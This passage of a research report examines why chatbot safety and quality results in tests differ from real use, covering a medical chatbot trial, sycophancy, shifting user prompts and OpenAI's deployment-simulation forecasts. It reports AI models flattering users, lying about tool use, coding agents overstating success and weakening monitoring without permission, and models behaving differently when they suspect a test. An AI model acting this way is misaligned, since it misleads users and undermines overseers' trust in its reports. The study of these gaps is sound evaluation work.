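The largest drop from a model's test results to its results with people comes from a randomized trial in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to read scenarios about everyday medical problems, choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites. An answer about the conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from a list drawn up by four doctors.

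| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used chatbots. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

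On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less often than when they had the full scenario. People's final answers named one at least 34 points less often than that. What people typed explains at most 26 of the 60 points lost, or a little over two-fifths. The true share is probably smaller, since the models also made mistakes. For example, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

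However, when Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, they found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) recommends testing whether models do the same before they give advice.

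The larger loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. A transcript that contains a correct diagnosis would pass most tests of the model, even if the patient believed a wrong one afterward.

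Standard tests did not predict these results. Some models scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

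The trial ran in the autumn of 2024, and newer models might produce better questions or clearer explanations. But tests of newer medical chatbots often still use written cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, but doctors wrote all the cases, so the result doesn't show how it would perform with patients' own descriptions.

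Bean's participants were also paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms. People in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and leave things out. A study at one hospital comes closer to ordinary use. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors supervised all the conversations and stopped none of them for safety reasons. In up to six, a doctor corrected the chatbot or added something. The researchers did not compare the chatbot with any other way of taking a history. With no safety stops among 98 patients, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at about 3%.

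### Sycophancy with real users

The best evidence on honesty from studies of real users concerns sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models these conversations as background and asked them for advice on ten personal conflicts. In each conflict, users of a Reddit forum had decided the person asking was in the wrong. An AI judge counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

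Without any background, the rate of sycophantic replies ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a student's real conversations as background raised the rate by 25 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for Gemini, but only 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, showed no significant change.

Conversations that had nothing to do with the students also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so much of this increase may come from having a long conversation of any kind rather than from the model knowing the user. The students' gender and politics made no significant difference, though a study of 38 people could detect only large differences.

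The sycophancy rate rose most, by 45 points for Gemini and 33 for Claude, when the researchers condensed each student's conversations into a short memory profile and told the model to personalize its reply. Turning on such a feature changes the product, but the results for full conversations reflect a change that users alone can cause. If the share of Llama's requests that come with a long history rose from 20% to 60%, its sycophancy rate on questions like these would rise by about 10 points, and a test that starts every conversation from scratch would miss the increase.

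Simulated users are also a problem for sycophancy tests, which often measure whether a model gives way when a user disagrees. For *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

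Whether the assistant was right affected the simulator's replies more than it affected real users' replies. After a challenge, the simulator pushed back 49% of the time if the assistant was wrong and 21% if it was right, while real users did so 24% and 19% of the time. The simulator sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Much of the pressure in such a test therefore comes when the model should change its answer, so giving way is often not sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement more as people do, but pushed back far too often. An AI judge labeled all the replies, and Huang did not check the labels against human ones made under the same rules.

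Human studies offer less evidence on refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports how 480 people judged different ways of refusing a request, but not whether a model refuses some people more often than others. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) is more relevant because it covers 450 real programming conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from WildChat. In 138 of them (31%), the model said at least once that it could not do something. The rate varied sharply with what the user seemed to misunderstand about the model. Most of these statements were about the model's abilities and were not safety refusals, but they still count toward the refusal rate. As users learn what a chatbot can't do, they will presumably stop asking for it, and the refusal rate will fall without any change to the model.

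## How much the people and prompts reaching chatbots change

ChatGPT's users and their requests have changed a great deal since OpenAI launched it in November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracked the consumer product until July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's economists and a colleague at Harvard used software to classify 1.5 million conversations by topic and purpose.

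Judging by first names, ChatGPT's early users were mostly men. The news site Quartz reports that about 80% had typically masculine names at launch. According to OpenAI, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. These figures leave out anyone whose name doesn't clearly suggest a gender. Use also grew faster in lower-income countries. Work messages increased throughout, but personal messages increased faster, and their share of the total rose from 53% to more than 70%.

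OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% of consumer requests to 32.2% (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%, and coding help has fallen to 4.6% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026).

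At least 19% of this traffic changed type in a little over two years, by the arithmetic in the second section. If ChatGPT had refused 1% of work requests and 4% of personal ones, the fall in work use alone would have raised its refusal rate from about 2.5% to 3.0%.

The people using ChatGPT kept changing too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English, and that adoption has grown fastest in Africa and Asia relative to 2023 levels. A safety test written only in English therefore misses the main language of most users. The share of messages sent by users over 35 rose about 5 percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and more than 10 points in France and Czechia.

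### What the usage figures can't separate

Some of these trends come from changes in OpenAI's products. The consumer data exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chat app. The programmers who moved their work to Codex may still be OpenAI customers. Messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and that rise could have happened without any new users.

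The figures also depend on how OpenAI sampled and classified the messages. In the 2025 study, work made up less than 30% of messages by that summer, but more than a year later it made up 32.2% in the newer data. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the newer data also show a smaller rise in requests for information than an earlier release did. A change in OpenAI's methods is a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in work use, so it's safer to compare dates within one release than across two.

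Existing users can also change their habits, so an operator's query mix could change even if its users stayed the same. OpenAI followed a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in kinds of task is weaker evidence, because a running count of tasks tried can never fall.

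### Changes over a season and a week

Anthropic's March 2026 report on its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, compares conversations on claude.ai in November 2025 and February 2026. Over those three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to students being on winter break, a temporary effect, and partly to new, more casual users, a lasting change in who uses Claude.

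Anthropic's June 2026 report finds that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, about twice the change between November and February. At weekends, people ask more about medical problems, investments and emotional support. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An operator who compared a Tuesday with a Saturday could easily conclude that its users had changed, and a test built from one week's prompts could miss much of what people ask during the year.

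New users can also get different results from the same kind of request. People who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and 4 when it also accounted for the model, country and type of use. If newer users' share of conversations rose from 30% to 50%, a 4-point gap would lower the overall success rate by 0.8 points, and reweighting by topic would not predict that drop. The gap doesn't prove that users learn to write better prompts, because Claude judged which conversations succeeded and people who got poor results may have left before reaching six months.

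The mix of queries also changes when people use programs that act for them. Claude Code, a programming tool, breaks a job into many smaller requests, and Anthropic's classifier counts each as a separate task. Developers who move from the chat app to Claude Code therefore change the query mix of both, even if they are still building the same software.

### Comparing the prompts themselves

Prompts on the same broad topic, such as work or writing, can differ greatly. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, therefore compared the wording and meaning of real prompts using their LENS framework.

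Seegmiller and Preum took their data from WildChat, which holds about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to use their chats, and recorded times and IP addresses, which give a rough location. People who accept such an offer are not a random sample of ChatGPT users, but few public collections contain this much information. Seegmiller and Preum used only the first message and reply from each of the 479,000 conversations labeled as English.

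They divided the prompts in three ways:

- **Time:** 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts, which they call months.
- **User group:** eight groups, based on how early people appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. Each IP address counted as one user.
- **Region:** nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

Pairing these sets of prompts gave 192 settings, in each of which a model trained on one set had to answer the other. The two sets differed by time in 64 settings, by user group in 56 and by region in 72.

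### How MAUVE measures a shift

A *prompt distribution shift* is a measurable difference between two collections of prompts. LENS measures it mainly with MAUVE, which other researchers developed to compare machine-written text with human text. MAUVE converts each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that prompts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then groups the embeddings into clusters and calculates the share of each collection in each cluster. These shares are written *P* for the old prompts and *Q* for the new ones.

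MAUVE blends the two collections in varying proportions, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, and calculates how far each one is from the blend:

*x* = exp(−*c* KL(*Q*‖*R*)),  *y* = exp(−*c* KL(*P*‖*R*))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*r*), which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant *c* is usually 5. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points (*x*, *y*) trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it.

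Identical collections score 1, and collections with no clusters in common score about 0.004. If the clusters were the three topics of the hypothetical chatbot in the second section, its shift from coding to health questions would score about 0.89, although 30% of its traffic changed type. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the prompts match. Real calculations use many more clusters, so they can also detect changes within a topic.

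Seegmiller and Preum calculated MAUVE from 1,000 prompts on each side. For comparison, they scored 72 pairs of random samples from the whole collection. The last three columns of the table show results from a separate performance test.

| How the prompts differ | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
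| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

All three kinds of split produced far more shift than random sampling. When the split was by time, the shift grew with the gap between the periods. Later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions. This is good evidence that prompts change substantially in about a year, at least on this service.

The extreme score for regions is harder to interpret. One of the Paris prompts printed in the paper is in French, although the data are supposed to be in English. Seegmiller and Preum picked examples that were unusual for the other region, so this one doesn't show that French was common. But if the language filter let through many French prompts, part of the regional difference is a difference in language.

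### What the 73% loss means

To test performance, Seegmiller and Preum trained three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3-8B, separately on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 trained models. Each set contained prompts from one population and the replies OpenAI's models had given. They compared each trained model with an *oracle*, their term for the same base model trained on prompts from the population being tested. Both models answered the same 100 new prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better reply or declared a tie.

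The paper's abstract summarizes the results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of these head-to-head comparisons lost by the model trained on other users' prompts, not a 73% fall in its performance. A model can lose every comparison even if its replies are only slightly worse each time.

LENS tests two models on the new users' prompts, so it shows how much a developer might gain by training on data from those users. It doesn't measure how much worse a model gets when its users change, which would require testing one model on both its old users' prompts and its new users' prompts.

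Training on newer prompts gave a modest gain. Excluding ties, the model trained on older prompts still won about 45% of comparisons. The corresponding models for user groups and regions won about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The study also provides little evidence about the results that concern most safety evaluators. GPT-4o judged helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail together, so the results contain no separate measure of honesty. Seegmiller and Preum used a version of WildChat without the toxic conversations, which presumably removed many prompts that a model should refuse. Their models learned to follow instructions from only 5,000 or 10,000 examples. A commercial chatbot learns from a much wider range of data, so it probably depends less on whether its training prompts resemble those of its latest users.

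### Why a small shift came with large losses

User groups differed from each other slightly less than time periods did, yet models lost about twice as often across user groups as across time periods. The size of a shift therefore didn't predict how often models lost across the three kinds of split, though it was a somewhat better predictor within each kind. Both the shift and the losses grew as time periods got further apart. The model trained on prompts from Tokyo also did better than usual on prompts from California, which were unusually similar to Tokyo's by MAUVE (0.54). But it still lost 77% of the time, far more often than models tested across time periods, where the average MAUVE was the same.

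Part of the discrepancy comes from the design. For user groups and regions, the oracle was trained only on prompts from the population being tested, but for time, it was trained on prompts from every period up to and including the one being tested. When the test used month 7, for instance, the oracle was trained on months 0 to 7, and one of the models it was compared with was trained on months 0 to 3. About half of the oracle's training data therefore came from the same months as the other model's, which would narrow the gap between their results.

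That still doesn't explain why the models lost almost every comparison between user groups. Two copies of one model, each trained on 10,000 prompts from the same website, should be more evenly matched. Differences in reply quality don't seem to explain the losses either. Some groups may have had better replies to learn from, since WildChat includes several OpenAI models, but a model trained on better replies should also have won on other groups' prompts. Losses were high nearly everywhere, with a standard deviation of only 4 points between settings.

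A more plausible cause is that the same people wrote both the oracle's training prompts and the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but not near-duplicates, and they found that high-volume users often reused templates. The two Pennsylvania prompts they print both ask for scripts about college sports, and the two distinct Massachusetts prompts both ask for "vividly detailed" stories. A few prolific users may well account for much of the data from some regions. An oracle trained on their earlier requests would have learned their favorite formats, which would help it on the test prompts but has little to do with where those users live.

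This explanation fits low-volume users less well, because their prompts were more varied. The comparison itself may also have favored the oracles. Two experiments would help settle the question. One would train pairs of models on random samples of WildChat, which should produce about as many wins as losses. Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift between random samples but trained no models on them. The other would ensure that no person's prompts appear in both the training data and the test. Until someone runs these experiments, the near-total losses are weak evidence that new groups of users get much worse service.

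### How benchmark prompts differ from real ones

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the harmful requests in HarmBench and a similar benchmark, AdvBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful behavior.)

Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by shared distinctive words and by embeddings. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to each other (0.18 to 0.19) was 3.1 to 3.5 times their average similarity to the real queries (0.055 to 0.057).

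This ratio reflects both how far benchmark prompts are from real ones and how narrow the benchmarks are. A few hundred recipes would also be more similar to each other than to a broad sample of conversations. Separating the two effects requires knowing how similar the real queries are to each other. If that figure is also around 0.05, much of the ratio reflects the variety of ordinary conversation. Two other measures of distance did separate the benchmarks from real queries, but by those measures the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. A model's score on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its score on the other.

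Kaur also points out that a sample of ordinary use contains little information about deliberate attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench could be very unlike everyday conversations and still resemble the rare malicious requests they are supposed to represent. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The comparison is more relevant to over-refusal, since most ordinary requests are harmless.

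### An earlier study of prompt weights

Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues raised a similar concern about capability tests before most of this usage data existed. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), they argued that weighting all test questions equally assumes a particular mix of uses, which may not match anyone's actual use. They tested models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 on three reasoning and common-sense benchmarks and one news-summary benchmark.

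Siska and colleagues grouped questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together, then changed the weights within the groups. Some models moved as many as five places in the rankings. They also tried 100,000 random sets of weights. On the three reasoning and common-sense benchmarks, a model's score could change by up to 10%, while on news summaries it changed by at most 3%. The top two models on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, swapped places in about half of the random weightings. On news summaries, models almost never swapped places.

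The 10% figure is an extreme among 100,000 attempts. For a model that gets 60% of ANLI's 1,200 questions right, a typical random weighting would move the score by only about 1.4 points. The top two models often swapped places, which suggests that they were almost tied to begin with and that a buyer had little reason to prefer either.

Random weights also imitate new users poorly, because they raise the weight of one medical question and lower that of another, so most of the changes cancel out. When nurses start using a chatbot, the medical questions all gain weight together. If the model is unusually good or bad at those questions, its average score could move much further than under a typical random weighting.

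## Misbehavior rates in tests and in production traffic

A model can misbehave hundreds of times more often in a test than in use. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote forbidden harassing content in reply to 21.0% of the relevant prompts in Challenging Prompts, one of the company's standard safety tests. In production traffic (real conversations with a deployed product, here ChatGPT), it did so in about 63 of every 100,000 replies, or 0.06%. OpenAI built the test from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, so the two rates should not be expected to match. The test rate can also be lower than the production rate. The test recorded a 0.0% failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing, but such content appeared in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

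These figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted to forecast the real rates before releasing a model. Their method, *deployment simulation*, replays recent real conversations with the new model's replies. They also separate the forecast error due to changed conversations from the error due to everything else, which few other studies of real traffic have done.

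### How deployment simulation works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in service and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from GPT-5.2's recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
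4. An AI grader labels the replies for each known kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label GPT-5.4's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The messages are a random sample, so they have the same mix of queries as the period they came from, and nobody has to sort requests into types or reweight them. The method regenerates only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but this didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

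The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore describe only part of the traffic. People who choose a temporary chat may well be asking about more sensitive things than other users.

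The researchers tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. The other nine mostly cover dishonesty, such as making up facts or lying about using a tool. None measures over-refusal or a fairness gap, so the study doesn't show how well the method would forecast those.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error of a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had.

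| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
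| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

Deployment simulation did best at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Over three launches, the rate for a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

That difference comes from only five cases. In three of them, Challenging Prompts produced no extremist content from either the old or the new model, so it predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the scores are 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10. When the rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9.

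Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× across all the launches. For GPT-5.4, simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not significantly better overall (p = 0.66). Simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change is necessarily wrong by at least 1.5× in those 11, and an operator can't know beforehand which categories will change that much.

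Simulation also gave better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected two mistakes in the analysis after seeing the real rates. They also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts they filed before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

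The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this kind of deception would almost disappear, falling to 1.7 per 100,000, but it became three times as common, rising to 35.2.

### How much of the error comes from changed conversations

A forecast can fail because people's conversations changed after the sample or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. This gives three rates for each category:

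- *A*, the forecast: GPT-5.4 in the simulator, with GPT-5.2's conversations
- *B*: GPT-5.4 in the simulator, with GPT-5.4's conversations
- *C*, the real rate: GPT-5.4 in the product, with GPT-5.4's conversations

The overall error is then the product of two others:

*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*)

Only the conversations differ between *A* and *B*, and only the environment differs between *B* and *C*. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software ChatGPT used. They say they have since fixed this.

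The 2.5× figure probably overstates the effect of the change in users. The conversations in *A* contain earlier replies by GPT-5.2 and those in *B* contain earlier replies by GPT-5.4, and these replies can influence what the model writes next. The counts also vary by chance. A behavior with a true rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear about 10 times in 200,000 replies on average, but the count could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 18. Chance has therefore likely inflated the largest of 20 such errors.

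Even so, 2.5× may seem like a lot for a few months, when the topics of ChatGPT messages took two years to shift by about a fifth. The explanation could be that rare behaviors depend on rare conversations. Suppose all of a model's hateful replies come from a type of request that makes up 0.1% of traffic. If that share grows to 0.25%, the rate of hateful replies rises 2.5 times, though only 0.15% of the traffic has changed type. In the notation of the second section, with each type's rate *r* fixed and its share changing from *s* to *s*′,

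*R*′/*R* = Σ (*sr*/*R*) × (*s*′/*s*)

The new misbehavior rate divided by the old one is an average of how many times as common each type of request has become, weighted by how much that type contributed to the old rate. So the rate can reach 2.5 times its old value only if at least one type of request becomes at least 2.5 times as common. That can happen quickly, as it did with tax questions to Claude before the US filing deadline.

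Rates also varied considerably while a single model was in service. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that, for the median category, rates varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next. For the categories that varied most, the change between models was greater. OpenAI also changed system prompts and made other adjustments during those weeks, so the model does not count as unchanged in this report's sense. Weekly samples are also smaller than those for a whole deployment, so their rates vary more by chance. The comparison therefore may not show that users matter more than models for most kinds of misbehavior.

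The researchers sampled from a long period to cover seasonal differences, but they now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. They say their forecasts hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled, which could change with a new tool, a world event or the season. They also warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what the model can do.

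### Simulating the tools as well

The environment is hardest to imitate when a model works as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model make up the tools' responses.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to the network. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. Simulated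 misbehavior rates for GPT-5.4 were also close to the real ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of this kind for internal coding work, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's regular measurements. But OpenAI's employees are unusual users, so a forecast that is accurate for them may not be accurate for customers, who may give vaguer instructions or be less able to spot a false report of success.

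### Conversations from another time or another group

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat were correct about which of two models would do worse on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

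That is a modest loss of accuracy for using conversations that are two to three years old and come from a different service, but some forecasts were much worse than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found the worst forecasts where people's use had changed most. Errors in the six categories they considered most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and misrepresenting finished work, were about 37 times as large as in the rest. This ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all misalignment categories, so it is better evidence of which categories WildChat predicts poorly than of how large the errors are.

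All six categories concern honesty, so an auditor who relied on old public chats would forecast honesty least reliably. The likely cause is the missing-type problem described in the second section. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so a model had few chances to lie about a long task.

Differences between groups of users at about the same time can be larger. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used the same AI graders on two sets of real coding sessions, 8,600 in all. One set came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the other from staff at Transluce, the AI research organization where Zhang works. Agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. They seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission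 in 1.9% and 0.0%, respectively.

The public rate of overstated success was about 18 times Transluce's. But the two groups used different models, and each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks, so we can't tell from Zhang's figures how much of the difference is due to the users.

### Agents that behave worse in tests

Replaying real conversations also removes most of the signs of a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. For six groups of conventional tests, it answered yes between 98.9% and 100% of the time. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

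Models rarely mention unprompted that they might be being tested. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 26.8% of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. They compared how often the agents handled it well in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model that recognizes a test to behave better than usual.

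Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models with the largest gaps also misidentified the purpose most often. For example, an agent that takes a task to be a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that would stop it in a real job.

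This experiment shows that the wording of a test can change results even when the users stay the same. Mistaken guesses may not explain the whole gap between tests and real use, though, because even carefully matched situations can differ in the people and tasks involved.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits. A model's inference about what its testers want can therefore greatly change its refusal rate.

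*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that a newer model responds to the mere mention of a test. In a task that tempts models to cheat, adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the line also told the model what the benchmark measured. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

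Anthropic's own figures also suggest that its newer models take more notice of tests. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, reports signs that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gets these figures by inspecting the model's internal activity. But it gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, an omission that cheema (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Nobody can correct a test score for this effect while even its direction is unknown.

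### The same prompts through an app and an API

ChatGPT's app and API gave different results in long conversations with a simulated user (see the first section). Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, have since compared app and API access for four companies' models, using posts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues.

For 1,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault, an AI judge looked for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the author, softening criticism, and accepting the author's account of the situation. For a fourth kind, *moral sycophancy*, the researchers described each of 1,000 other conflicts from both sides and counted a model as sycophantic if it told both people that they were not at fault. The table combines all four kinds.

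| Model | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These differences can't be due to the users, because the prompts were identical and every conversation started afresh. Most of them can't be due to random variation either. Klem and Peters sent each prompt to the apps three times, and their conclusions held in all three rounds for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and type of sycophancy. They couldn't tell which feature of the apps was responsible. System prompts that ask for a warm tone are an obvious possible cause.

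DeepSeek's reversal comes almost entirely from moral sycophancy, which was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that this may partly reflect the value Chinese culture places on harmony, but the same company makes the app and the API, so culture alone doesn't explain the difference. They also describe the app as more principled, which their measure can't establish. A model that blamed both people in every conflict would score 0%, even though it would be just as inconsistent as one that blamed neither. The app's lower score may simply mean that it finds fault more readily.

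When the interfaces differ this much, the overall rate can change just because users move between them. If a tenth of ChatGPT's requests for this kind of advice moved from the API to the app, its combined sycophancy rate would rise by 1.8 points. An operator that tracked only request topics would not be able to tell why.

### Logged-in users and blank sessions

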